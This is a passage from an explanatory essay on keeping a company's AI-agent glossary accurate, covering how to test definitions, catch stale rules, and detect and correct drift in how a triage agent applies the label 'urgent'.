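| Average of all seven features | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A second model had condensed each long description from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire. These descriptions usually worked, but the one for frequent use of "like" reproduced only a third of the effect. Single synonyms were much less reliable. Gemma suggested "detailed" as a synonym for a word that stood for long answers, but asking for a detailed answer did not make its answers longer than usual. A reviewer judging by meaning alone would probably have approved "detailed" and rejected "lack", although only "lack" had the intended effect.

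### A plug-in check before approval

A company could adapt plug-in evaluation to test a glossary entry before a person approves it. The triage agent would label a set of past tickets twice, once with an instruction that uses the word "urgent" and once with the proposed definition in place of the word. If the definition captures how the agent uses the word, the two sets of labels should match.

Suppose the company tries this on 200 tickets. The agent picks out 52 when given the word and 40 when given the definition, with 36 in both sets, so the results differ on 20 tickets. A model can give different answers to the same request, so the company also runs the first version again and gets different results on 6. The rest of the difference needs another explanation. If 13 of the 16 tickets picked out only with the word come from angry customers, the agent is probably reading "urgent" partly in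 its everyday sense. The reviewer could ask for a plainer label, such as "four-hour reply".

Applying the method to glossaries is an inference, since Hewitt and colleagues measured the style of a small model's answers and their study involved no glossary. The check can also miss a misreading that affects the word and its definition equally, so people need to label some of the tickets themselves, using the definition. A second model is a weaker substitute because two models can agree with each other and still differ from the people who approved the text. The word "lack", for example, had its odd effect on both Gemma and Gemini.

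### Approved rules that go stale

A rule can also become wrong because the world has changed. Suppose the company's contracts require a reply within two hours from July onwards, but the glossary still lists four hours. The entry was right when a person approved it, and no agent has misread it. Nobody has proposed a change, so there is nothing to review at the gate.

A rule's age is poor evidence that it is out of date. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* reports that 40.4% of the 448 files with a traceable history had only one recorded modification, but cautions that this doesn't show the files are outdated. The history comes from pull requests that AI agents submitted, so it may leave out many edits that people made directly.

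The study classed 48.2% of edits to GitHub Copilot instruction files as reactive, meaning that they came within 14 days of an agent's pull request that had failed or drawn heavy review. That timing doesn't prove that the pull request prompted the edit. But if maintainers often do wait for a failure, a stale rule that causes no visible trouble can stay in place for a long time, especially as reviewers seldom point out outdated content.

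Keeping instructions in several files adds to the problem. Among the more popular projects with instruction files, 42.2% kept them in more than one format, for different coding tools. The AGENTS.md file for the location-tracking app Dawarich lists Prettier as the tool for checking code layout, while its CLAUDE.md file lists Biome. In a sample of 386 pairs of matching sections, 16.1% could lead an agent to act differently depending on which file it read. Some of these differences may be deliberate, since half of all the pairs covered different parts of a project. A maintainer who updates one file can easily overlook the other, because matching sections often have different headings.

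Periodic checks can catch such rules, though the study's data don show how often to make them. At the support company, each entry could also list the facts it relies on, such as the reply times in customer contracts. Whoever changes a contract would then know to reread the entry for "urgent". The list won't help with facts that nobody wrote down, so it's also worth looking at how agents use the word.

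### Comparing use with definition

Suppose the triage agent gradually comes to treat anger as a sign of urgency. The entry still reads "reply within four hours", and the contracts haven't changed. In October the company receives 1,000 tickets, 200 of which require a four-hour reply. The agent labels 200 tickets "urgent", so the monthly report looks normal. But 50 of those tickets come from angry customers with no such deadline, and the agent has left the label off 50 tickets that do have the deadline because the customers wrote politely.

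To find this out, the company can draw 40 labelled and 40 unlabelled tickets at random, mix them and hide the labels. A person who knows the contracts then decides, using the approved definition, which tickets are owed a four-hour reply. At a minute each, this takes 80 minutes.

Some labels will be wrong even without drift. If 5% of labelled tickets normally fail to meet the definition, the company could investigate whenever 6 or more of the 40 fail. In October a quarter of labelled tickets fail, so this rule would trigger an investigation about 96% of the time, compared with less than 2% in a normal month. These figures assume that the reader makes no mistakes.

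The unlabelled tickets give a weaker signal, since only two or three of the 40 would be missing a label they should have. If the company records contract deadlines in machine-readable form, a program can list every unlabelled ticket that has a contract deadline. People would then only have to look for deadlines mentioned in customers' messages, such as an invoice due that day.

The check shows that labels no longer fit the definition, but it doesn't identify what has replaced it. If the reader notices that the mislabelled tickets tend to be angry ones, the company can sort the whole month by tone and deadline. For October, the shares labelled "urgent" would be:

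| | Angry customer | Calm customer |
|---|---|---|
| Reply due within four hours | 60 of 60 | 90 of 140 |
| No such deadline | 50 of 100 | 0 of 700 |

Tone should make no difference within either row, but here it raises the share of tickets labelled from 64% to 100% for those with a deadline, and from zero to half for the others.

The company would also benefit from keeping a set of test tickets that people labelled when they approved the definition, and running the agents on it regularly. Because the tickets stay the same, a change in the results would suggest that the agents have changed. The agents need their usual notes and access to past tickets during the test, or it will miss drift caused by either. The test set also can't show that customers have started to write about new kinds of problem, so the company still needs fresh samples.

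How often to compare depends on how quickly the damage grows. Let *c* be the cost of one comparison, *d* the cost of a month of unnoticed drift, and *q* the chance that drift begins in any given month. If the company compares every *m* months, drift lasts *m* ÷ 2 months on average before someone finds it. The average monthly cost is then roughly

*c* ÷ *m* + *q* × *d* × *m* ÷ 2,

which is lowest when *m* = √(2*c* ÷ (*q* × *d*)).

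In the example, *c* is 80 minutes. October has 100 wrong or missing labels, which take 400 minutes to correct at four minutes each. If *q* is 5%, the best interval is 2.8 months, so the company should compare about once a quarter. If broken promises to customers raise the loss from drift to 3,000 minutes a month, it should compare every month. The company can only guess *q* until it has made several comparisons.

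### Correct the use or change the definition?

When use and definition differ, someone has to decide which is wrong. It helps to ask what would happen if every agent started following the written definition. In the October example, 50 more customers a month would get the prompt reply the company promised them, and 50 angry customers without a deadline would return to the ordinary queue. The paging rule would again protect the right tickets. The definition still serves its purpose, so the company should correct how agents use the term.

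The answer is different if the contracts now promise a reply within two hours, the glossary still says four, and the agents have read the contracts and already label every ticket that is owed a two-hour reply. If they followed the glossary instead, the company would break its promises. A person should change the definition through the gate, like any other redefinition.

Widespread use is not enough to justify a new definition. On Lewis's account, the convention is what the agents do, even if the glossary says otherwise, but that doesn't make it a good convention. In the naming game, a letter could win because of a quirk in how the model handled its memory, or because a few agents never used any other letter. If a company updates its glossary to match whatever its agents do, it also approves conventions that spread through such accidents.

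Drift can still reveal a real need. Staff may want to find angry customers quickly, but the glossary has no word for them. As with "blocked", the company could add a label such as "upset" and return "urgent" to its approved meaning.

Reminding the agents of the definition is not enough to correct the use. Staff should also fix the wrong labels on recent tickets, since agents may copy them, and remove any private notes that link anger with urgency. They should do this for all the agents at about the same time, because in the games a few agents that kept to another usage could sometimes get the rest to adopt it. A reviewer may also want to add "an angry tone alone does not make a ticket urgent" to the entry. This addition would change the glossary, so it needs approval even though it only restates what the entry was meant to say.

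Whether the company corrects the use or the definition, it should record the dates between which the two differed, so that nobody later misreads October's labels.
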